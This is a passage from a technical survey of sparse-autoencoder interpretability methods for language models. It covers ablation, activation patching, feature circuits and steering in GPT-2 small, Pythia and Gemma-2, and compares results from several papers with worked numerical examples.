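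Another limitation is that the scoring counted any word other than the right name as a failure, including words that aren't names. On the prompts that Makelov and colleagues used in 2024, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one about 99% of the time, but the right name was its top prediction only about 91% of the time. Many failures may therefore not come from confusing two people. An ablation could also shift the logits of both names without changing the top prediction, and counting right answers would not detect that shift.

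### Separating a city's country from its continent

IOI prompts differ in names that appear in the text. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested facts that the model has to recall. It used RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing related facts. For example, if Toronto's "country" features are set to their values for Tokyo, the model should place Toronto in Japan when asked for its country but still in North America when asked for its continent.

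GPT-2 small gets few such facts right. Chaudhary and Geiger removed the cities it got wrong and those whose names take more than one token. The remaining 40 cities gave 3,200 patches. They trained a mask on 70% of these patches to choose which features to swap, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the rest. The test was easy because the same cities appeared in training and testing.

They compared four public SAEs with two alternatives. The baseline swapped individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. The upper bound was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the known right answers to learn a rotation of the activation space that puts the country and the continent on separate axes. The table gives the percentage of right answers when the aim was to change the country.

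| What they swapped | Country changed (layer 1) | Continent kept (layer 1) | Average (layer 1) | Average (layer 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| SAE trained to preserve outputs | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| SAE trained to preserve outputs and later activations | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

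The last two come from Braun and colleagues. Changing the continent instead gave similar averages.

The high DAS scores mean that the two facts lie along separate directions, which an SAE could in principle have found. Only OpenAI's SAE matched the neurons, and the neurons may not separate the facts at all. The mask swapped 89% of the coordinates to change the country and 12% to change the continent. Swapping nearly all of them would always change the country but would keep the continent only when both cities shared one, which fits the results of 96% and 46%. OpenAI's SAE had nearly the same pattern in layer 1, where the mask swapped about 70% of the active features.

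Poor reconstruction accounts for some of the low scores. In layer 1, replacing the activation with the reconstruction from Bloom's SAE, without swapping any features, left the model with only about half its knowledge of the cities. But in the same layer, the reconstruction from the SAE trained to preserve outputs and later activations left the model with about 1% of its knowledge, yet swapping that SAE's features changed the country correctly 86% of the time.

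Cunningham and colleagues' IOI patches in Pythia-410M measured whether a set of features could move the output to a target. Chaudhary and Geiger also required everything else to stay the same, and the SAE features mostly failed that requirement. Their test was small, with 40 cities and two facts.

### Patches that work through an idle pathway

A patch can be misleading even when it has exactly the intended effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

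Consider patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the second unit, which passes it on to the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction represents the input, but the patch has opened a route that the network otherwise never uses.

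Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction that represents the order of the names in IOI prompts, once among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after it. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. When the reduction is above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the patch.

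| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three main name mover heads. In the MLP, most of the effect came from the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons together slightly helped the model get the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

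Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted the measurements but rejected the label "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that carries a signal faithfully can also have a disconnected part. When they removed that part from the third unit's direction in the toy network, patching along the remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful.

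That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling it to length one, as the original definition of a patch requires, would strengthen their case, but doing so gives an output of 5. The remainder of the mixed direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders lie along it. So we can't tell from this toy network whether the test is sound.

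Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction has too little effect in GPT-2 small. It changed the model's prediction to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they take this as a failure to find anything. A logit gap can shrink by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so closing nearly half the gap is a large effect for one component. Neither view justifies citing that MLP direction as the place where the model stores the order of the names.

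Neither paper tested SAE features. SAE training doesn't usually search for directions with a large effect on the output, so it should be less likely than DAS to produce such mixtures. It could still produce one if a feature's encoder responds to a difference that later layers ignore and its decoder direction has a component that affects those layers. The risk is greatest for SAEs trained on MLP neurons. Makelov and colleagues consider it smaller in the residual stream, where the Pythia-410M and RAVEL patches were made, because all earlier updates to a token must pass through it. A simple check is to patch the whole activation as well. If patching a few features has an effect that patching the whole activation lacks, the feature patch may have opened an idle pathway.

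### The closing-parenthesis tree

Patching and ablation usually measure a feature's effect on the output, but they can also measure its effect on another feature. Cunningham and colleagues used them this way to trace how one feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M becomes active. The feature is active on text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of the closing parenthesis.

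They found the parenthesis feature's highest activation, M, and sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between M/2 and M. Then they ablated the features in the previous layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each ablation reduced the parenthesis feature's activation. Repeating the procedure for the top-ranked features gave a tree that reaches back through the layers. One would expect earlier features to detect the kinds of text that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

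Many features in the tree resemble features in neighbouring layers in meaning and direction. The residual stream carries a vector forward unless something changes it, so a strong link between two similar features may show only that information persisted, not that the model computed anything new. The sample also contained only contexts in which the parenthesis feature was strongly active, so the tree shows what activates the feature in those contexts but not how much of the model's ability to close parentheses depends on it.

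### Circuits of features and errors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of tracing into a general method, with a way to measure how much a circuit explains. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each SAE. They treated each feature at each token as a node in the model's computation. They did the same with each SAE's reconstruction error, so the features and errors together make up the exact activation.

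A node's importance is its indirect effect, which is the change in an output measure m when the node takes its value from another prompt. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If m is −3 on "The teacher" and patching one feature from "The teachers" raises it to −1, the feature's indirect effect is 2.

Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients. Ordinary attribution was accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points. For example, if m is the square of an activation that goes from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4. The gradient at 0 is 0, so ordinary attribution gives 0. The average gradient over ten evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 2 is 2.2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an estimate of 4.4.

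A circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, plus the strongest connections between them. To test one, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the prompts and calculated

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

m(nothing) is the score with every node set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3.3 and m(nothing) is 0.5, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.8. They measured completeness by keeping everything except the circuit. If the rest of the model still performs well, the circuit has missed something, so the ideal faithfulness for the rest is 0.

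The task was to make verbs agree with their subjects, in simple phrases and in harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. Marks and colleagues built circuits from neurons in the same way for comparison.

| Measure, on new prompts | Feature circuits | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed to explain performance | Fewer than 100 for most of it | About 1,500 for half of it |
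| Nodes to remove before performance disappears | A few | Hundreds |

This is stronger evidence than a ranking of single features, because it tests both whether the chosen nodes are enough and whether the model works without them. However, the first row makes the features look better than they should, because an error node is a vector of 512 numbers and may contain much that no feature describes, while a neuron is one number. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged performance, though removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The second row is less open to this objection, since removing a few features was enough even with every error node still in place.

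Marks and colleagues also started their measurements at layer 2. Features in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and the new prompts didn't always use the same words as the prompts used to find the circuit. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how the model gets from words to the subject's grammatical number.

They interpreted one circuit by hand, the one for subject-verb agreement across a clause like "that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. This algorithm is plausible, and the model seems to handle prepositional phrases similarly, as in "The secretaries near the cars". But to keep the circuit small enough to read, they raised the threshold until it had 86 nodes. At that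 size its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance.

Marks and colleagues also grouped contexts with similar activations or gradients to find thousands of model behaviours, then generated circuits for them automatically. In one group, Pythia-70M predicts "to". One feature promotes this prediction after words that often take an infinitive, and another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition. The same prediction can therefore depend on different features in different contexts. Marks and colleagues present these circuits as examples and leave systematic evaluation to later work.

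### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

The most practical test in the paper was whether people could use feature labels to change a classifier's behaviour in a way they had chosen beforehand. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a set with equal numbers of each combination of gender and profession, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

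The team found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier. For each feature, they examined the text that activated it and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to profession. Many of these concerned gender, including some that promote words associated with women. The team then ablated all 55.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Profession, worst group (%) |
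|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without the 55 features that people chose | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without the 55 neurons that most affected gender accuracy | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

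A gender score of 50% means the classifier's output no longer depends on gender. The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses, with the lowest accuracy.

Ablating the features raised the classifier's accuracy on profession by 27 percentage points, so it did not simply damage the classifier. The people choosing the features never used the balanced labels, but their choice worked as well overall as one made with those labels. They couldn't try the same approach with neurons because almost none were interpretable. So the labels given to these features largely matched the features' effects on the output.

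However, this output comes from a classifier that the researchers added. It learned to use whatever in Pythia-70M's activations helped it separate the two groups, whether or not Pythia-70M itself uses that information. Some of the ablated features affect Pythia-70M's own next-token predictions, which is how the team recognised them, but the improvement in the table measures only how much the classifier had relied on the ablated features.

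## Adding a feature to steer the output

Ablation can only show what a feature does on text where it is active, whereas steering can activate a feature on text where it would normally be absent. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Arabic feature in their one-layer transformer. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its highest observed activation, and sampled continuations. The samples shifted from the expected sequence towards Arabic script, consistent with the feature's label.

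Whether steering appears to work can depend entirely on how strong it is. In the made-up model used earlier to explain logit weights, each unit of the feature's activation adds 3 to the logit of an Arabic letter. Suppose that after "10", before steering, the letter's logit is 12 below the logit of the next number, which the feature doesn't affect. An activation of 2 adds 6, so the letter is still about 400 times less likely than the number. An activation of 6 adds 18, which makes the letter about 400 times more likely.

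### Adding and clamping

Researchers steer in two main ways. They can add a fixed multiple s of the feature's decoder direction d to the model's activation x, giving x + s·d. Or they can clamp the feature, as Bricken and colleagues did, by fixing its activation at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* describes a clamping procedure that encodes x, changes the feature's activation from z to α, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error, which is equivalent to changing x to x + (α − z)·d.

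| Feature's natural activation | Multiple of d when adding 4 | Multiple of d when clamping at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | −2 |

Clamping a feature to a chosen value strengthens it on tokens where its natural activation is below that value and weakens it where the activation is above. Adding a fixed amount always shifts the activation in the same direction, but on tokens where the feature is already strong, the total can be far higher than any natural activation.

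Some researchers steer without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, for example, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov raised a feature's activation and passed only the decoded result to the next layer. Their steered text therefore reflects both the change to the feature and the loss of whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### How strong to make it

Steering has no default value, unlike ablation, where zero is a natural choice, or patching, which takes its value from another prompt. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's maximum activation by 14 different factors, chose the best factor on half of their instructions and tested it on the other half. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) used a strength of 5 for every feature. *Controllable LLM Reasoning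 via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) started at a strength of 15 and lowered it by one at a time until the output stopped repeating itself.

When a feature is added too strongly, the output usually becomes repetitive. Arad and colleagues gave a Gemma-2 model the words "She saw a" and steered it with a feature for hair. At a low strength, the continuation didn't change. At a better strength, the model described a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and at a high strength it wrote "hair" over and over.

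Strong steering can make a model repeat a word, partly because steering usually adds the same vector at every token, whatever the model has just written. Suppose each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the logit of "hair", and that logit is normally 8 below the best alternative when the previous word was already "hair". At a strength of 10, the logit is still 3 below the alternative, but at 20 it is 2 above and may stay there for every later token.

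Layer normalisation causes a large steering vector to weaken the information about the prompt that later layers receive. If the residual stream has a length of 50 and steering adds a vector of length 200 at right angles to it, the total length is about 206. Dividing by this new length shrinks the original contents to about 24% of their usual size.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering on maths problems could make Gemma-2 models repeat "Since". Xie's remedy was to reduce the strength after each token according to

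αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set how quickly the strength falls. With ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength falls to an eighth of its starting value after one token and to a twenty-seventh after two. The steering is therefore strong at the start, and the model generates the rest of the text mostly without it.

Stronger steering makes responses worse even before the text breaks down. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the strength steadily reduced how well responses followed the user's instruction, for every steering method they tried. As the strength increased, the intended concept generally became more prominent in later layers, while in earlier layers it became more prominent and then less so. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with large strengths producing more of the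 target behaviour but less fluent text.

### What a steered output can show

The Arabic experiment shows that adding the feature's direction can make the model write Arabic. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature when it continues a list of numbers, since the feature is normally inactive there. The evidence that the model relies on the feature comes from ablating it on Arabic text.

Adding s·d uses only the decoder direction, so steering also doesn't test whether the encoder works. Bal found features in toy networks that steer the output this way but never activate when they should.

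Steering may also put the model in states that it never reaches by itself. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under assumptions they consider practical, almost surely no prompt can reproduce a steered activation. Exact reproduction is a strict standard, because prompts are made of discrete tokens and even a tiny edit is likely to produce an activation that no prompt matches exactly. The theorem alone doesn't show whether a steered state is close enough to ordinary ones for the later layers to respond normally.

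*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that some departures from the natural distribution are harmless, while others activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs. This is the same danger as in the patching example, where a mixed direction activated a dormant pathway. Steering is therefore better evidence about the model when the feature stays within its natural range, on text where it is sometimes active, than when it is set to several times its maximum.

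### Input and output features

Many features that detect a concept are poor at producing it. Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores to separate these roles. Both scores start from the 20 tokens for which the feature has the highest logit weights.

The input score uses the token with the highest activation in each of up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these tokens that are also among the 20 promoted tokens. A feature that is most active on the same words it promotes scores close to 1.

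For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. They then found the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's predictions and calculated

(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this value minus its value without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token that reaches first place with a probability of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.8. If the best of the 20 tokens ranks only 20,000th, with a probability of 0.00001, the score is 0.000008.

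The hair feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Yet at a high strength, that feature made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A low output score means that a feature doesn't promote the tokens its decoder direction seems to point to, but the feature can still affect the output in other ways. The "primary" feature promotes the tokens that usually follow "primary".

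Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those that did often produced words that go with the feature's own word. For instance, a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

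The input score may work less well in Pythia models. Because their embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, an early feature could detect "primary" without its decoder direction promoting that word.

Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. Arad and colleagues counted how often any of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random instead made no significant difference. Selecting by score within late layers raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the gain didn't come only from favoring those layers. Some improvement was to be expected, since the output score and the count both measure whether steering promotes the same 20 tokens.

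Labels based on what activates a feature can also be misleading about the effect of steering with it. Xie looked for features that become more active when a prompt asks for a particular format, then used them to steer the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B on prompts without that request. Steering with three features whose labels related to JSON, a data format, produced valid JSON 44%, 26% and 0% of the time. Two other features had labels that seemed unrelated to lower case, yet steering with them made the model write entirely in lower case 91% and 92% of the time, compared with 0% without steering and 80% when the prompt asked for it.

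### Simple baselines beat SAE steering

Wu and colleagues compared SAE steering with other methods on 500 concepts, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were the labels of SAE features in Neuronpedia, a public database, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The task was to respond to an ordinary instruction while incorporating the concept.

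Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and it is zero if any rating is zero. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, Gemma-2-9B was asked how to say "good evening" in French while an alcohol feature was clamped at a high value. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added advice to drink responsibly. The response got 1 for fluency and 2 for both instruction-following and including the concept, so its overall score was 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

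| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

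LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. The difference in means, a simpler method, subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and uses the result as the steering direction. It did better than the labelled SAE feature on 59% of concepts on average.

For the last row, Wu and colleagues chose the feature whose activations best separated text with the concept from text without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but made steering slightly worse. A feature can therefore detect a concept very well and still work poorly for steering the output toward it.

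Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which were generated automatically and tended to describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas. The other steering methods also had 144 examples per concept to learn from, while SAE training uses no labels. *AxBench* therefore shows that SAE features chosen by label were a worse tool for this task, not that SAE features have no causal effects.

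### How much better selection helps

Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Their scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times those in *AxBench*. But even before they removed any features, their scores of 0.293 and 0.387 were higher than those in *AxBench*, perhaps because they used different instructions or because ratings from a language model are unstable. Selection therefore improved their own scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features had low output scores, while the scores for LoRA and prompting covered all the concepts.

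Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of *AxBench* in May 2026. They also replaced the labels, using tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and not in other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a separate clamping value for each feature, between 100 and 575.

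With these changes, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA on several of the sites. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the features usually produced what their new labels described. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as those in *AxBench*.

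The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because the LoRA score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retrain LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Their method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The two responses to *AxBench* disagree about why selection helps. Arad and colleagues attribute most of the gap to features with low output scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score helped only modestly. To their surprise, their features steered better than random ones even when chosen purely by correlation with the tags. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well, so another possibility is that steering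 a concept an SAE has split among several features requires all of them.

These studies also test different things. *AxBench* starts with a concept and measures how well an SAE can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with many features and tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their results are good evidence that some features have the effects their labels describe, but not that a typical feature does. They regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model and consider it useful mainly in research, where it can confirm a feature's label.

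### Whether the effect is the same in every context

A feature that steers well on average may still have different effects on different prompts. In July 2026, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* to measure this variation. The method removes a feature instead of adding one, so it measures effects at the feature's natural activations.

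For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded how removing it changed every logit, and compared the directions of the resulting vectors of changes. Suppose removing a feature for France changes the logits of "France" and "French" by (−2, 0) in one context and (−1, 0) in another. These changes point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, although one is twice as large. If the second change were (0, −1), the similarity would be 0 and the feature would have effects in two directions.

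The experiment used two groups of features from three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The factual features help change which country the model assigns to a city in RAVEL, the benchmark that Chaudhary and Geiger used. The in-context features were active on at least 90% of prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a made-up rule or translating a word by following examples. The table combines the results from all three SAEs.

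| Effect of removing the feature | Factual features | In-context features |
|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Mostly along one line, but not a stable direction | 22 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Several directions | 2,036 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No pattern could be assigned | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

The table leaves out another 8,750 factual features that had fewer than eight usable contexts. Among the features with an assigned pattern, effects were diffuse for 93% of the in-context features and 55% of the factual ones. For the simplest task, copying a word from a random sequence, none of the 14 selected features had a stable direction or even a few recurring ones.

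The in-context features can still be important. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to a set of words. Removing nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 94% on average. A feature that helps with copying should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so we would expect its effect to be diffuse. But this also means that adding its decoder direction at a fixed strength doesn't reliably produce any particular word.

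About a fifth of the factual features had effects confined to a few directions (14% in the ReLU SAE and 36% in the TopK SAE), and almost none had effects in just one. This result is more surprising, because one might expect a feature for France to promote the same few words everywhere.

The large share of features without a pattern limits these conclusions, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their claims to such features. They also counted any effect larger than numerical zero and compared only the directions of effects, not their sizes. A feature that barely matters could therefore look inconsistent because its tiny effects point in many directions.

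### Predicting side effects in small models

Most of these steering results have not been checked on GPT-2 small or anything smaller. The pinned Arabic feature comes from a one-layer model, but *AxBench*, its rebuttal, the studies of input and output scores, and the analysis of effect geometry all used Gemma-2 models. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) is an exception. It reports results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M as well as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

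Duan steered with 300 features in each model, adding one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token. Stability, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the logit changes in different contexts align with the average change. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

Duan aimed to predict both measures without steering, using statistics such as how often a feature is active, which other features are active at the same time, how large its logit weights are and how closely its decoder direction resembles those of other features. Steering a feature whose direction is close to many others is likely to disturb those features too. Duan fitted a regression to some of the features and used it to choose groups of other features predicted to steer cleanly or messily. The table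 shows how these groups behaved on new text.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions worked for both measures in GPT-2 small, although the evidence for collateral was weaker and was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia-70M they worked only for stability, and the features predicted to be clean also had larger effects on the logits. In the two larger models, only collateral improved, and the difference in stability was not statistically significant. The best single predictor in GPT-2 small was crowding, while the best predictor of collateral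 in Pythia-70M was the size of the logit weights.

For small models, the stability scores may matter more than the predictions. Even the features Duan expected to be messy scored 0.54 in GPT-2 small and 0.80 in Pythia-70M, compared with about 0.2 in the larger models. So the scattered effects Hoang and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B may be less common in small models. Part of the difference could come from where Duan steered. In Pythia-70M, only one layer remained after the edit, which left little opportunity for context to change the edit's effect. The SAEs also differed between models, and one unit of steering is not equally strong in all of them.

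Duan's edits were also small. Guo and colleagues showed that at small strengths, attribution already predicts a feature's effect on a given prompt almost exactly, though it requires a gradient for that prompt. In GPT-2 small, Duan also tried strengths of 0.5 and 2. The features predicted to be clean were more stable at every strength, but their advantage in collateral effects faded at 2. Duan measured changes in the next token's logits and in later features, so it is unclear whether the predictions hold at strengths high enough to change the topic of a whole passage.

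## What the reconstruction leaves out

Ablation, patching and steering usually leave the reconstruction error in place, so they can't show how much of the model's output depends on information that no feature carries. To measure that, researchers replace the real activation at every token with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and see how much worse the predictions become. In the colour example, this replacement changed the logit from 0.87 to 0.

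### Loss recovered

An increase in loss is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often compare it with the increase from removing the activations altogether. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation, which requires running the model on the same text three times: with the original activations, with the reconstructions and with the activations set to zero.

loss recovered = [L(zero) − L(reconstruction)] / [L(zero) − L(original)]

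If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.4 with the SAE's reconstructions and 5.0 with zeros in their place, the fraction of loss recovered is (5.0 − 3.4)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 80%.

In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, an SAE with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They thought the 79% measured something real, since ablating and pinning individual features had the expected effects. But they warned against reading it as the share of the layer they understood. Some of the features that contribute to the score have no clear meaning, and the researchers expected each further gain to require more and more features.

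*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that the score rises slowly in GPT-2 small. The SAEs in the table reconstruct the layer 8 residual stream, with about 35 to 44 features active per token.

| Features in the SAE | Loss recovered, compared with zero | Loss recovered, compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
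| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The last column shows the results when activations are replaced with their average instead of zero. The SAEs are the same, but the share of the loss they fail to recover is about 1.5 times as large.

### A lenient reference point

Using zeros as the baseline makes SAEs look good because zeroing the residual stream removes all the information the later layers use, including which token the model is reading. If the loss with zeros in the earlier example were 11 instead of 5, the same SAE would recover 95% of the loss instead of 80%, although its reconstructions would be no better.

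Zeroing the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer removes less information, since the token's starting vector and the attention layer's output still reach the logits. The difference between 79% for that model and 98% for GPT-2 small therefore doesn't show that the GPT-2 SAE is better.

An SAE can recover a high percentage of the loss added by zeroing a layer and still leave the model noticeably worse than the original. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced Pythia-70M's layer 2 residual stream with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means it became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.69. If zeroing the layer had left the model guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, the loss would have been 10.8 and the SAE would have recovered about 94% of that increase.

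Another way to measure the damage is by how much training it undoes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors can make a model perform like one trained with only 10% of the compute. That result comes from a much larger model than those considered here.

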